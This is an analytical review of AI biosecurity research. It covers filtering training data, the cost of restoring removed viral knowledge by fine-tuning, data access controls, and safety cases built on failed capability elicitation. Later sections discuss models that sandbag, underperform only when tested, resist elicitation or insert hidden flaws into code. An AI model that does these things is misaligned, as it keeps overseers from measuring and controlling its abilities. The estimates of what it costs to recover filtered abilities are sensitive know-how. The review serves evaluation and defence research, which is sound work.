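Withholding data may not prevent a dangerous result if there is another way to reach it. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose restricting access to some data on viruses. They acknowledge that their proposal assumes a model needs data closely related to an ability in order to gain it. They expect laboratory measurements of how viruses behave to matter most, because this behaviour is hard to predict from a genetic sequence alone. But they note that several models already use only sequences to predict viral fitness, which is roughly how well a virus replicates. If models can generally predict viral behaviour this way, restricting the measurements would achieve less.

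An attacker may also need less knowledge than a legitimate scientist does. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that misuse tolerates more failure, because a failed weapon has less serious consequences than a failed medicine. A model that is usually wrong could therefore still be dangerous if it is occasionally right, and an average score can hide this.

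### Whether the weights lack it

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can keep knowledge out of a language model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text with documents on threat-related biology removed. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, many of them harmless, but models trained on the remaining text scored no lower on general tests.

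The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous facts. The questions were too easy to guess, since always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

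A low score could mean that the knowledge was present but suppressed, as in a password-locked model. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which leaves the training data alone and later disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous topics. Both methods lowered scores on hazardous questions by similar amounts. But after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, the scores of the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered, while those of the filtered models did not change. The encyclopedia text contained little that could teach the answers, so the models with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge all along, and the filtered models probably did not.

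The researchers had trained these small models only until the unfiltered one got half the original questions right. Filtering has also failed elsewhere, as in OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini. Casper and colleagues suggest that it works when developers remove a whole scientific field, but not when they remove a niche topic or try to prevent a general tendency such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that part of this pattern arises because technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents that a filter can find, whereas a model can be toxic without knowing any precise facts.

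#### Models of proteins and genomes

Developers also filter the training data of biological sequence models, which learn from proteins or genomes much as language models learn from text. These models are usually small, and developers often publish their weights. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins.

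Filtering made every model worse at predicting viral protein sequences and had almost no effect on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. In predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from scaling as the unfiltered models did on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. This is encouraging for developers, who need safeguards that still work on larger models.

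However, a single family of viruses accounted for about 77.5% of the largest filtered model's lost ability to predict sequences, and it was the only family for which the researchers were confident that mutation predictions had become worse. A good average result therefore doesn't show that a filter protects against the viruses that matter most. The researchers also trained each model only once, so some differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

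Other work suggests that a model can learn about viruses without training on any. *ViroBench* (2026) tested genome models on classifying viruses and generally found that exposure to varied viral data mattered more than model size. But one model trained on no viral sequences was still highly competitive. The paper suggests it learned from the remnants of viral DNA that many organisms carry in their genomes. This result weakens the case for filtering viral data, but it doesn't show that the model had a dangerous ability, because classifying a virus is much easier than designing one.

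A model can also contain more knowledge than its output reveals. The developers of Evo 2, an open genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) reports that a simple classifier trained on Evo 2's internal representations could still predict some properties of viruses about as well as one using a model trained without filtering. Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar check on their own models and found that filtering had modestly degraded the internal representations too. In the largest model, precision at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch fell by 2.8 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore examine a model's internals as well as its answers before claiming that it lacks some knowledge.

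### Whether the attacker can supply it

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their filtered models on threat-related scientific text. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. An attacker therefore needs far more data to teach a model a subject than to unlock knowledge it already has, as in the password-locked models.

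Even so, 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text the models were originally trained on. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the experiment as showing how much training it takes to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

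O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder for an attacker to get than the computing. The collection they used contains 24,453 documents, and its creators reported spending over $200,000 on it and its accompanying tests. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, at least 200 times the estimated cost of the computing. Truly dangerous data might be even harder to assemble, because fewer people have the expertise. But nobody has measured how good the data must be, and an attacker might manage with a worse collection than one designed for research.

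An attacker could also put the missing information in the prompt without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each paired with a short passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

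This failure is less serious than it may seem. O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little when a search tool supplies the information, because a person can usually find that information too. The test also required only one fact from one passage, so it doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine many sources into a working plan, which is where a model would help an amateur most.

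Supplying the missing data to biological sequence models has proved cheap. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, which restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost under $80. The cost rose steeply with model size, and they suggest it could become an obstacle for much larger models. But even if it rose with the square of the model's size, fine-tuning a model ten times as large would cost only about $8,000.

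This estimate does not include finding and preparing the data. The researchers consider this omission reasonable because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. The estimate also measures prediction rather than the ability to cause harm, and there is no accepted way to convert one into the other.

Studies of Evo 2 found a weaker recovery. Black and colleagues fine-tuned the model on viruses its developers had excluded from its training data, then tested it on a hazard-related prediction about a virus it had never seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score rose from about 0.5 to 0.59, while a specialised tool scored 0.8. Nobody knows what Evo 2 would have scored without the filter, so this result doesn't show how much of the lost ability returned. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes another experiment, in which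 less than an hour of training on one chip produced an improvement that extended to closely related viruses not in the training data.

That last result can be reconciled with Maiwald and colleagues' finding that data on one family of viruses did little for a model's performance on others, if the benefit depends on how closely the available data resemble the missing data. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*. Harmless material from a nearby field recovered part of a missing ability, and more distant fields recovered less. A filter that removes only the most dangerous documents may therefore leave an attacker with useful substitutes.

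### Whether training can find what nobody supplied

Training might produce knowledge that both the weights and the attacker lack. SFT rarely does, because the model learns mainly what the demonstrations contain. RL with a reliable checker can, because each result gives the model new information. In a security exercise, a model can discover an attack that no document describes, since the checker shows whether it worked. Missing data is therefore a weaker barrier in cybersecurity than in biology, where each reliable check requires laboratory work.

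A filter may weaken a model's knowledge without removing it. If the model still succeeds once in a hundred attempts, training with a checker can restore its ability.

A model may also infer some missing knowledge from permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model still scored higher after the same training, but an attacker cares about how well the filtered model performs, not how it compares. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has approved.

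### What else an attacker may lack

Data is only one of the things an attacker needs, and some of the others are easier to replace.

| What the attacker lacks | What can partly replace it | What limit remains |
|---|---|---|
| List of tasks | Published tests and scientific literature | Choosing the steps that matter still takes expertise |
| Demonstrations | Weaker demonstrators, or the model's own successful attempts | The model may copy systematic errors, or never succeed at first |
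| Checker | Automatic tests in cybersecurity; answer keys and model graders in biology | A grader may reward answers that look right but fail in practice |
| Hands-on knowledge | Written advice, images and videos | Novices in a laboratory trial gained no clear benefit from models on the core tasks |
| Machine-learning skill | Coding agents, which write and run programs | Agents still make mistakes that someone has to notice |
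| Computing power | Rented chips | Long RL runs and very large models remain expensive |

In the first row, the attacker has an advantage over the evaluator because an attacker needs only one workable route, not a list that covers every serious threat. But the attacker still has to break that route into tasks a model can practise, and someone who doesn't know the field may choose tasks that are easy to score but irrelevant to the result.

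Machine-learning skill is probably the barrier that has weakened most. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, report that someone with no background in biology used a coding agent to repeat much of the earlier work on Evo 2 in one weekend, for about $760. Fine-tuning made the model much better at predicting the viruses in its training data, but its improvement on viruses kept out of training was not statistically significant.

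The person was a former AI engineer who could draw on published code that Black and colleagues had not had, so the experiment doesn't show that a complete beginner could do the same. The agent also lost track of an earlier correction after a restart, and its user didn't notice. Righetti and colleagues consider the risk from the resulting model low, because other public models already do better on some of the relevant tasks. This also limits filtering, since removing data from one model achieves little if an attacker can download a more capable one.

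Computing power has also become a weaker barrier. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the protein model AlphaFold 2 probably cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 now. The public collection of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. If dangerous abilities depend on data of this kind, cheaper computing and better coding agents will not be enough to reproduce them. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, but expect its importance to vary between biological problems in ways that are hard to predict.

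Training that takes little compute doesn't replace hands-on knowledge either. An attacker who restores everything a filter removed has a better predictor of sequences, but still has to turn its predictions into something physical. None of the filtering studies tested that step.

### Restricting access to hazardous data

If data is the hardest thing to replace, controlling it could do more than filtering each model separately. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five "Biosecurity Data Levels", which sort pathogen data by how much it could add to a model's dangerous abilities. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Higher levels range from data on general patterns in viruses to data on variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural ones.

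The controls become stricter at each level. At level 1, users would need managed access, and the provider would keep records and watch for unusual activity. Level 2 would add identity checks, level 3 would require approval for each use, and level 4 would require screening in advance. For the two highest levels, researchers would run their programs in a secure computing environment that holds the data, and they could take out only results that had passed a check. For the most hazardous data, the environment should also stop researchers from taking out the weights of models trained there, which could contain much of the same knowledge.

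The proposal covers only newly created data. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) notes that nobody can recall hazardous data once it has spread across the open web. The controls would not have prevented the fine-tuning experiments on proteins and genomes, because those used public sequences. Their value depends on whether models will learn something important from future data that they can't learn from existing data. The US government's Genesis Mission, which Axios also mentions, aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets, so decisions about new data may come soon.

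The evidence for the proposal is suggestive. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data on a given viral family to predict it well, which supports controlling data on selected families. But the levels also assume that measurements of what viruses do are particularly important, and the filtering studies didn't test this because they removed only sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their categories as hypotheses that need testing. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, supports managed access but says that experts still have to work out which data need the most protection.

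#### Objections from open science

Many researchers are wary of restricting data because free access speeds up research and lets others check the results. Restrictions could also hold back work that protects people. Black and colleagues note that limiting what models can do with viruses may slow vaccine design, which matters most during an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the access levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak, when scientists around the world needed data on a new virus immediately.

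Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This answers part of the objection, but somebody would have to recognise the outbreak and apply the exemption quickly. Scientists also prepare for new diseases by studying related viruses beforehand, when no exemption would apply.

Bureaucracy is another concern. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that committees controlling access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to answer a request, and that scientists have called some decisions arbitrary. They propose clear technical rules, guaranteed response times and an independent appeals process. They also want public funding for secure computing, because small laboratories could not otherwise afford to comply. These measures would reduce the burden if governments carried them out, but the existing system was also well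 intended and still causes long delays.

The strongest argument for the proposal is its narrow scope. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related policy paper in *Science*, recommends restricting a small set of pathogen data, reassessing the limits regularly and keeping almost everything else open. But the restriction is useful only if that set contains the data that matter, and researchers don't yet know which those are. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, since data published in one country are available in all of them.

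### Whether delay is enough

The main objection to relying on missing data is that the protection weakens over time. Laboratories publish new results, open models improve, and coding agents could collect facts now scattered across many papers' appendices. A developer who filters a model's training data today can't know what data an attacker will have in two years, and nobody can withdraw published weights.

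Defenders of filtering and data controls can accept this. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful training sufficiently difficult. Cost and delay still reduce the number of people who can do it. Suppose 1,000 groups want to misuse a model, and each of three separate obstacles stops nine out of ten groups that reach it. Only one group gets past all three. If coding agents remove one obstacle, ten groups get through, which is much worse than one but still far better than 1,000.

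The calculation assumes the obstacles are independent, but they probably aren't. A well-funded group can hire engineers, rent chips and pay for data, so a group that overcomes one obstacle will probably overcome the others. Filtering and data controls therefore offer more protection against amateurs than against states or large organisations.

The calculation also assumes that every group has to do the work itself. Once one group has restored a model's missing ability, it can publish the new weights, and everyone else can use them with almost no extra work. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable other safeguards. The relevant delay is then the time until the first capable group publishes, which could be short even if most groups could never do the work.

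Keeping the data secret helps with this problem because fewer people can restore the ability. Secrecy doesn't help when the sequences are already public, and one determined hobbyist may then be enough to restore it. The case for delay is therefore stronger for new, closely held data than for a filter that removes public data from an open model's training set.

The value of the delay also depends on how others use it. Righetti and colleagues recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and overseeing laboratories that run experiments remotely, because these checks apply even when an attacker has a capable model. Governments could use the time gained from filtering and data controls to put such checks in place; otherwise, attackers will face the same weak defences a little later.

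## What a failed attempt to elicit shows in a safety case

When a model fails a test of dangerous capabilities even after determined elicitation, its developer may want to use the failure as evidence in a safety case. Engineers in other dangerous industries have made such cases for decades. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers maintain them from the start of a system's development until its retirement.

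The simplest safety case for an AI model is an *inability argument*, which claims that the model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked one out in detail for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, and noted that developers at the time mostly relied on such arguments, sometimes without stating them. Shah and colleagues point out that once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, an inability argument is no longer sufficient and the developer needs additional safeguards.

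One claim in the template concerns technical people who are not security experts. It states that the model can't make them as good as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. A failed attempt to elicit that ability supports the claim if four things are true:

1. The test tasks represent the danger, so a model that fails them could not give this help.
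2. The evaluator's elicitation was at least as strong as a real attacker's would be.
3. The elicitation would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
4. The gap between the measured score and the danger threshold is large enough to cover the remaining error.

Goemans and colleagues treat their claims as either true or false, and suggest assigning them probabilities in later work. If a developer is 90% confident in each of these four premises and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If they are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. If any premise is false, the failed test is not enough to show that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe.

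Even a sound inability argument is only part of a safety case. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a full safety case would also cover, for example, the developer's safety culture and staff training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a broader inability argument, with several "red lines" that the model must not be able to cross, but does not claim that such an argument would be sound even for near-term systems.

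### Choosing the test tasks

Goemans and colleagues would test the model on two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. To decide which scores are dangerous, evaluators would measure how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. These measurements are imperfect because study participants don't have a real attacker's motives or practical constraints.

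For an inability argument, the tasks should be no harder than the real attack, and failing easier tasks is stronger evidence. Biology exams seem to be easier than laboratory work, so a low exam score would probably be reassuring, though a high one is hard to interpret. But a model may fail a test with irrelevant obstacles, such as the office-IT sections of the Cooling Tower range, even if it has the dangerous skill.

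Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest routes to harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is a sensible starting point, but models and people don't always have difficulty with the same tasks, so a model could fail on a route that looks easy and still help with another.

Commercial pressure can also bias the choice of tasks by giving evaluators a reason to pick ones the model does badly. Scores on separate skills may not show what the model can do when it combines them. Some methods of attack are secret for national security reasons, and developers who don't know about them can't test for them. Outside reviewers can check for biased choices, and government security agencies can advise on secret methods if they are willing to share what they know.

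### Bounding an attacker and bounding the model

Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most a human attacker could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or giving it tools. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates the most dangerous thing the model might do by itself in deployment, where real work may bring out behaviour that the tests did not. For example, a model might write sound code in tests and later insert hidden flaws into its developer's software.

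An attacker can use only the abilities they manage to elicit. If the evaluator's elicitation was stronger than the attacker's, an ability the evaluator failed to elicit will probably stay hidden from the attacker too, so it matters less whether the model has it. But a model acting on its own doesn't need anyone to elicit its abilities. In that case, the evaluator has to show that the elicitation would have revealed the ability if the model had it, and having more resources than any attacker is not enough.

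Missing expert demonstrations therefore weaken the two bounds differently. The bound for a human attacker depends on whether that attacker has the demonstrations. If amateurs don't have them either, the evaluator can still claim to have tried harder than an amateur could, but not harder than a state that employs experts could.

When a model acts on its own, the gap matters even if nobody in the world has the demonstrations. Training removes underperformance only if underperforming worsens the model's training score. Clymer points out that imitation doesn't ensure this when the demonstrators can't do the task as well as the model can. A model that perfectly copies a mediocre demonstration gets a perfect training score, however much better it could have done.

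Demonstrators can partly make up for limited ability by taking more time. A person can spend a week preparing an example of something a model does in five minutes, so Clymer thinks the problem might arise only with models far beyond human ability. But a model may surpass people at one narrow skill long before it surpasses them at everything, and an amateur may not manage in a week what an expert could demonstrate.

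The two bounds are also connected, because comparing the evaluator with the attacker assumes that the model responds to both in the same way. If the model recognises tests and underperforms only on them, an attacker weaker than the evaluator could still elicit more from it. Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that covers only misuse, but this seems to understate the risk for any model that can tell when it is being tested.

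### Whether elicitation would have revealed the ability

Evaluators can deal with sandbagging by arguing that it is unlikely or by training it away. Clymer lists three kinds of evidence that it is unlikely:

- The model can't work out how to sandbag.
- Its scores fit the trend from earlier models.
- It does worse on harder problems, as one would expect.

Clymer thought that models at the time were barely capable of the necessary reasoning. This evidence has since weakened. Taylor and colleagues reported in December 2025 that leading models already had many of the prerequisites, including the abilities to behave differently when evaluated and to imitate a less capable system. Trends are also a poor guide to abilities that improve unpredictably.

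Training sandbagging away works best when the training tasks include whatever the model is hiding. In Clymer's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random, and tests it on the other five. Suppose the model holds back on only one, such as secretly cooperating with another model. There is a 50% chance that this task ends up in the test set, in which case training never addresses the problem and the developer may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. If each task had many variants, some would probably fall in each set, but writing them requires the expertise that is missing.

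A model may also be able to tell that it didn't write the demonstrations. It could then imitate them faithfully in training and still hold back in its own answers. RL avoids this problem because the model trains on its own attempts, but it can fail in other ways. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can train models to resist elicitation by RL. Fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the suppressed abilities, but an evaluator without such examples can't use that remedy.

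How reassuring a failed attempt should be depends on how often the method would succeed if the ability were there. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous ability. If the method would reveal it 90% of the time, a failed attempt reduces that chance to

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability, and an elicitation method would reveal that capability only 30% of the time, a failed attempt lowers the chance only to about 15%. If three such methods all fail, and their failures are independent, the chance falls to about 8%. But methods often fail for the same reason, for instance because the model never makes a good first attempt for training to reinforce. In that case, trying more of them adds little evidence that the capability is absent.

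### Comparing the evaluator with the attacker

Clymer considers the assessment relatively straightforward for human misuse, because evaluators can compare the testers' labour and skills with the attackers'. For example, a hundred full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. The result depends on which attackers the evaluator considers. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends stating what tools, skills and resources an attack requires and considering attackers from novices to advanced groups.

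| Resource | Evaluator working with the developer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Weights, and versions without safeguards | Often only the public service; full access if the weights are public or stolen |
| Computing power | Usually more | Usually less, except for states and large organisations |
| Machine-learning skill | Usually more | Varies widely; coding agents reduce the gap |
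| Subject experts | Can hire some, but not those bound by secrecy | States may employ them; amateurs usually have none |
| Demonstrations and data | Public data and examples made for the test | States may have secret collections |
| Ways to check success | Simulations and safe substitutes | Real targets, at the risk of discovery |
| Time | Usually limited before release | Potentially years if the weights are public |

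An advantage in one row doesn't necessarily make up for a disadvantage in another. With the password-locked mathematics models, for example, one good demonstration often recovered more than RL did. An evaluator with a hundred times an attacker's computing power could therefore get less out of a model than an attacker with a few expert examples.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a state might have its own database of software flaws that evaluators can't use, and that better demonstrations can produce better performance. This weakens any evidence from the evaluator's own fine-tuning. They suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for the difference this data could make. This is reasonable, but the developer still has to guess how large that difference is.

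Attackers may also have more time than evaluators. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, describes a non-state attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This description is meant for setting standards to protect model weights from theft, not for elicitation, but it gives a useful scale. If "several months" means 60 working days, the attackers have 600 person-days. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and an evaluation of that length would need 30 people to match the attackers. Better access and more computing power can partly make up for the shorter time, but not if the work depends on slow, expert investigation.

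Goemans and colleagues also suggest when to stop elicitation. Against unsophisticated attackers, limited elicitation may be enough. Against the most capable attackers, evaluators should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the model no longer fails for avoidable reasons and further work brings little gain. They should also follow public leaderboards for new techniques. However, a lack of progress can be misleading, as it was in the robot-factory puzzles before the success rate jumped, and public leaderboards may miss better techniques because the groups that discover them keep them secret.

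Attackers can use techniques developed after the test, and no red team can anticipate them all. Clymer recommends repeating the evaluation as methods improve, which works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. Goemans and colleagues would also require a procedure for taking the model offline quickly if the safety case fails, though they warn that developers have strong incentives not to use it. A developer can't withdraw published weights, so a failed attempt to elicit a capability is weaker support for publishing the weights than for offering the model as an online service.

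### Leaving a margin for error

Even a good elicitation method may recover only part of a model's ability. The formula for the performance gap recovered (PGR) shows how much margin this requires. Rearranged, it gives

full = start + (measured − start) / PGR

Suppose a model solves 25% of the test tasks before elicitation and 40% afterwards, and the developer regards 60% as dangerous. If the method recovers half of the gap between initial and full performance, full performance is 25 + 15/0.5 = 55%, below the threshold. If it recovers only 40% of the gap, full performance is 25 + 15/0.4 = 62.5%, above the threshold. Full performance equals the threshold at a recovery rate of 15/35, or about 43%. Whether the 20-point margin between the measured score and the threshold is enough therefore depends on a fairly small difference in the recovery rate.

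This calculation also magnifies errors in the measured score. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 40% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. If the true score after elicitation were 45%, a recovery rate of 50% would imply full performance of 65%, so the model would be dangerous after all.

The formula is least useful when elicitation changes nothing. If the score stays at 25%, the formula gives full performance of 25% for any recovery rate above zero. But a method that recovers nothing would leave the score at 25% whatever the model's full ability. RL can easily recover nothing on a task where the model never succeeds at first. Before treating an unchanged score as reassuring, an evaluator needs separate evidence that the method would have raised the score if the model could do better.

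#### Whether recovery rates carry over

The recovery rate is the most doubtful number in the calculation because evaluators can't measure it on the model being assessed. They have to assume it is the same as the rate on test models with known hidden abilities.

This assumption is contested. On test models, recovery of hidden capabilities has ranged from almost complete to very poor, depending on the task and method. Capabilities may also be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from real sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues say that ten test models and a single team of testers are too few to support statistical guarantees.

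Clymer raises two further problems. Researchers can build a test model only around an ability they already know how to elicit, so the experiments can't show how well a method works on abilities that nobody can elicit. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform in the experiment that tests the elicitation method.

Clymer still thinks such experiments can be useful, because learning not to hold back is a simple change that should take few examples, however the model came to underperform. If elicitation works on several very different kinds of test model, that supports this theory, and it matters less whether any one of them exactly resembles a real sandbagger. This argument is reasonable for sandbagging but less convincing for a model that has never found a good way to do the task, since that model must learn more than just not to hold back.

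The way a developer summarises the experiments can determine whether they release the model. Suppose a method recovers 90%, 80%, 70% and 30% of the gap on four test models. In the example, the average of 67.5% would put full performance at about 47%, while the worst result would put it at 75%. The developer would release the model based on the average but not based on the worst result. Using the worst result is safer unless the developer can explain why the real model is unlike the test model on which the method recovered only 30%.

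#### Setting a lower limit

A developer can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest acceptable test score. If the danger threshold is 60%, the starting score is 25%, and the method may recover as little as 40% of the gap, the highest acceptable score is 25 + 0.4 × 35 = 39%. If the method may recover only 30%, the limit falls to 35.5%. This is one way to apply Goemans and colleagues' advice about conservative thresholds.

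Low limits sometimes trigger safeguards for models that aren't dangerous. Shah and colleagues note that safeguards are often expensive and can slow development or restrict beneficial uses. They also describe a buffer for progress between tests, since developers can't evaluate a model continuously. Developers express this buffer in months or in "effective compute", a measure of how much training a model has had. The margin below the threshold has to cover the elicitation error and the progress expected before the next test combined.

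### What rules and developers require

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act. Developers can also show that they comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide such models.

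The Code's section on elicitation requires signatories to match likely attackers, minimise both ordinary under-elicitation and deception such as sandbagging, and give the model the kind of tools it will have in normal use. Because of the sandbagging requirement, a developer can't rely only on having more resources than an attacker.

Under other parts of the Code, evaluators should have suitable access to the model, which can include its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that lower the scores. Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they can't find any despite an early search or the model is similar to one already accepted as safe.

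These rules address most of the resources in the comparison above, but not missing expert data. The Code's suggested techniques include fine-tuning, but its section on elicitation does not explain how a developer can match an attacker who has secret demonstrations. It also sets no minimum recovery rate. A developer could use every listed technique and still not know how much of the model's ability it had failed to elicit.

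The exemption for similar models could also pass on earlier mistakes. One condition for the exemption is that the new model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on quick benchmarks. If evaluators underestimated the reference model's capabilities, both models could be more dangerous than the developer believes.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tools, extra computing time and improved prompts, and also used versions trained to be helpful without refusing. OpenAI reported giving GPT-5 up to 12 attempts at each security exercise and some custom training, but did not specify which evaluations used the training. Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in security tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute found no mention of elicitation for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek,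 Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, though this doesn't prove that they did none.

Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task itself, but none of the three companies' entries explicitly mentions doing this. Removing refusals is not a substitute, because it did not bring out the hidden abilities in Taylor and colleagues' models.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's promise that the resources for elicitation will be "extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the developer's threat models. This wording could allow the developer to test with a smaller budget and estimate what a larger one would achieve. Such estimates are reasonable when scores rise smoothly with the budget, but they would miss a sudden jump or the effect of data that the developer has never seen.

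The right amount of elicitation is also unsettled. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind don't specify it, but they warn that if a developer does too little before releasing a model, someone may later discover a new technique that shows the model needed stronger safeguards all along. The effort a developer puts into elicitation should therefore depend partly on whether it could still add safeguards after release.
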